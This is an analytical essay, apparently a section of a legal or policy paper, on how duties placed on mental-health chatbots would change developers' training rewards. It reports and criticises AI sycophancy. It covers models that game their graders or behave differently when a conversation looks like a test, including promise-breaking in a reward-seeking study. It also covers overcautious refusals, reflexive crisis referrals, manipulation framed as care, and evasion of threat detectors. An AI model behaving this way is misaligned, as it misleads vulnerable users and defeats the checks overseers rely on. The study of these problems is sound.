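A model's behavior also depends on the product around it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared four major models in their makers' own apps with the same models reached through an API, the connection other companies use to build products. It found that sycophancy differed between the two, which matters for dividing duties between developer and deployer. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at conversations about suicide and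 self-harm, and that it had largely addressed this by changing the standing instructions in its own app. A small firm that used the model through the API and wrote its own instructions would not automatically get that change.

### What developers could reward instead

Clinicians could rate replies in place of ordinary users. They would mark down the agreeable answer about the antidepressant even if Mara loved it. But clinicians disagree with one another, as OpenAI found when it asked them to grade replies. They also still have to guess how a reply will affect the reader.

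Developers could instead ask people to rate an answer after they know how things turned out. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) tried this with simulated shoppers. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to make misleading claims about products, while one trained on ratings given after the shopper had seen the result of the purchase was more truthful and more useful. For Mara, a company could ask a month later whether she was glad of the advice. But it would be hard to tell which of several hundred replies had made the difference, and people who had relapsed, died or closed their accounts would not answer. Training on distant results can also be unstable, as Williams and colleagues found when they tried to train over as many as ten exchanges.

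Long test conversations can at least reveal problems before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a risk of self-harm or violence is apparent only from the conversation as a whole. It reports significant gains over the previous model, along with fewer refusals of harmless requests, which suggests that companies can make a chatbot safer without making it less useful. Outsiders can run such tests too. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, posed as teenagers in crisis and found that Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when the testers pushed back or changed the subject.

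Developers also train models on written principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Another model can compare two answers against such a document and pick the better one, which gives the developer a reward that does not depend on what users like. Under Anthropic's constitution, a user's reliance on Claude is acceptable only if the user would endorse it on reflection, which would count against flattering Mara every night. Public principles also help plaintiffs, who can compare a transcript with the company's own standard.

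Principles change little unless something enforces them. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. In October 2025, OpenAI added test sets for emotional reliance and mental health. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, an updated GPT-5 followed the company's rules 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version.

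### Models that learn what the grader wants

Whatever a developer rewards, a model may learn to get high scores from the grader, the automated process that evaluates its answers, instead of doing what the developer intended. The two are hard to tell apart because they produce the same answers whenever the grader scores answers correctly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

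The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy was taught that the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other was taught the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing a coding task. Late in training, the copy taught that the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other. Early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The models' choices had come to depend much more on what they had been taught about the grader.

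The experiment concerned code and honesty, not counseling, and Højmark and colleagues note that a model may behave differently in ordinary chat. The result is still a warning about every duty that depends on passing a test, because a chatbot might answer well when a conversation looks like a regulator's test and badly when Mara writes at two in the morning. Besides keeping its questions secret, a regulator should compare test results with real conversations that users have agreed to share.

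### If the law adds no duty

If companies owe users none of a counselor's duties, each will decide how much weight its training gives to users' welfare. The risk of bad publicity gives them some reason to avoid extreme flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days without a court order. But the ordinary flattery that users like would remain. On the other hand, developers would have no new legal reason to train their chatbots to refuse conversations about grief or depression.

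### Licensing and the loss of pushback

A ban on false claims of a license is easy to train for and leaves the rest of the conversation unchanged. A ban on unlicensed therapy would affect far more replies and might discourage good ones. In the challenging reply to Mara, the chatbot asks about her reasons and applies medical knowledge to her situation, so that reply looks more like clinical work than one that merely cheers her on. Training the chatbot to avoid anything clinical could therefore remove its best questions while keeping its sympathy. Developers could also comply easily by training it to refuse whenever someone mentions a disorder. Developers can measure needless refusals, and Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 declined only 0.34% of harmless but sensitive requests in its app. A broad ban would raise that rate because the law would punish forbidden answers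 but not unnecessary refusals.

### Coaching standards and the examination

The standards for coaches and peer supporters would lead developers to reward a chatbot for describing its role honestly, staying within it, and asking later whether the person got help. They would probably improve the answer about medication, since a good coach would say "talk to your prescriber." They would do less to improve the answer about a quarrel with a former partner. Coaches ordinarily discuss such quarrels, and models flatter people most in this kind of conversation.

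Training a chatbot to pass an examination would also carry any flaw in the marking into its behavior. If graders gave points for each referral, the chatbot might end every difficult conversation by recommending a professional. To prevent this, graders would have to deduct points for referrals that came too early or replaced an answer the chatbot could safely have given.

### Crisis protocols and reflexive referrals

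Deployers can meet a duty to disclose that the user is talking to software by showing a notice, which doesn't require training the model. A duty to refer suicidal users to help does affect training. The simplest way to score replies is to reward them for including a crisis line, with no penalty for including it unnecessarily. A chatbot trained this way will soon show the number to a widow who says she misses her husband, and people who see it every night will stop reading it.

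A better score would count needless referrals as errors and reward a follow-up question. In the Koko trial, a short follow-up led more people to report using crisis services. Oregon's duty to intervene further gives developers a reason to train models to follow up. Most of the other states' rules create an incentive only for the referral, not for the rest of the conversation.

### Liability for design

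Liability for harmful design would affect training more broadly than the other duties because a jury sees the whole transcript. It would give developers reason to test how models behave in long conversations and with vulnerable users, and to stop rewarding models for agreeing with users in ways that lead to injury. It would do little about loneliness or damaged friendships, because courts seldom award money for them.

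Developers who fear juries might also train their chatbots to end any conversation about suicide, since a refusal looks less damaging in court than a clumsy attempt to help. They might test less too, because a plaintiff's lawyer will want to show the jury any poor results, such as a model correcting course in only 10% of conversations. Courts could reduce this incentive by treating a failure to test as carelessness in itself.

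### A duty to protect other people

Reporting a threat is mostly a job for detection software and reviewers, so a duty to protect Daniel need not change what the chatbot says to Mara. The duty could lead developers to reward replies that calm an angry user, which OpenAI already tests for. It gives them no particular reason to reduce flattery in conversations without a threat.

Developers should keep the software that detects threats separate from the software that scores replies in training. If a developer penalized the chatbot whenever a conversation triggered a flag, the chatbot might learn to steer people away from the words that the software detects. The company would then see fewer threats, but Daniel would be no safer. Training the chatbot to press users for names and plans would give reviewers better information, but the chatbot would then be interrogating people who came to confide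 in it.

### Loyalty and confidentiality

A duty of loyalty would most directly affect the weight w. Before releasing a model, OpenAI compares versions partly by users' ratings and how much they use the product. Under a duty of loyalty, those figures could not outweigh evidence of harm to users. This duty is the most likely to address the nightly flattery that a floor would allow.

A duty of confidentiality could make it harder to train models to support users' welfare. For its hardest tests, Anthropic used conversations that people had chosen to share through a feedback button. If a law barred companies from using private chats even with permission, developers would have to rely on simulated users, who may behave differently from real ones. A rule requiring specific consent would protect people who want their chats kept private and still let others volunteer theirs, though the volunteers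 might not be typical users.

### Who decides what is good for the user

The welfare scores in the example are easy to accept because stopping an antidepressant without advice is risky. But if Mara's doctor had already agreed that she could stop and she wanted encouragement, the agreeable reply might be better, and a lecture about relapse would be condescending. A developer who fixed the scores in advance would get one of these cases wrong, so training should reward a chatbot for finding out which case it is in.

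Experts can also disagree about what counts as harm. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on requests about illegal drugs, the model sometimes refused, discouraged drug use, and then gave practical details about reducing the danger. The company's deliberately strict grading marked many of these replies as failures, but some public health workers would call such replies good care. If a developer trained only on the strict grades, people who were going to use drugs anyway would get less help staying alive.

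A model can also express concern for users' welfare while treating them badly. When Williams and colleagues let their trained models reason before replying, the models almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A grader that rewarded caring words could therefore encourage manipulation. Similarly, a company that decides what is good for its users can easily conclude that they need more of its product.

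OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that no single default could suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. A single definition of welfare could not suit them all either, whether a company or a state wrote it.

The least paternalistic solution would combine a narrow minimum standard with the user's own goals. Clinicians and people who have lived through mental illness could help set the standard, which would cover grave dangers such as encouraging users to kill themselves or to stop their medication suddenly. Beyond that, the chatbot would ask users what they wanted from the conversations and whether they wanted to hear disagreement, and graders would judge replies against those answers. Mara, for example, might say that she wanted to get over her former partner. Replies telling her every night that he deserved whatever he got would then score badly against her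 own goal.
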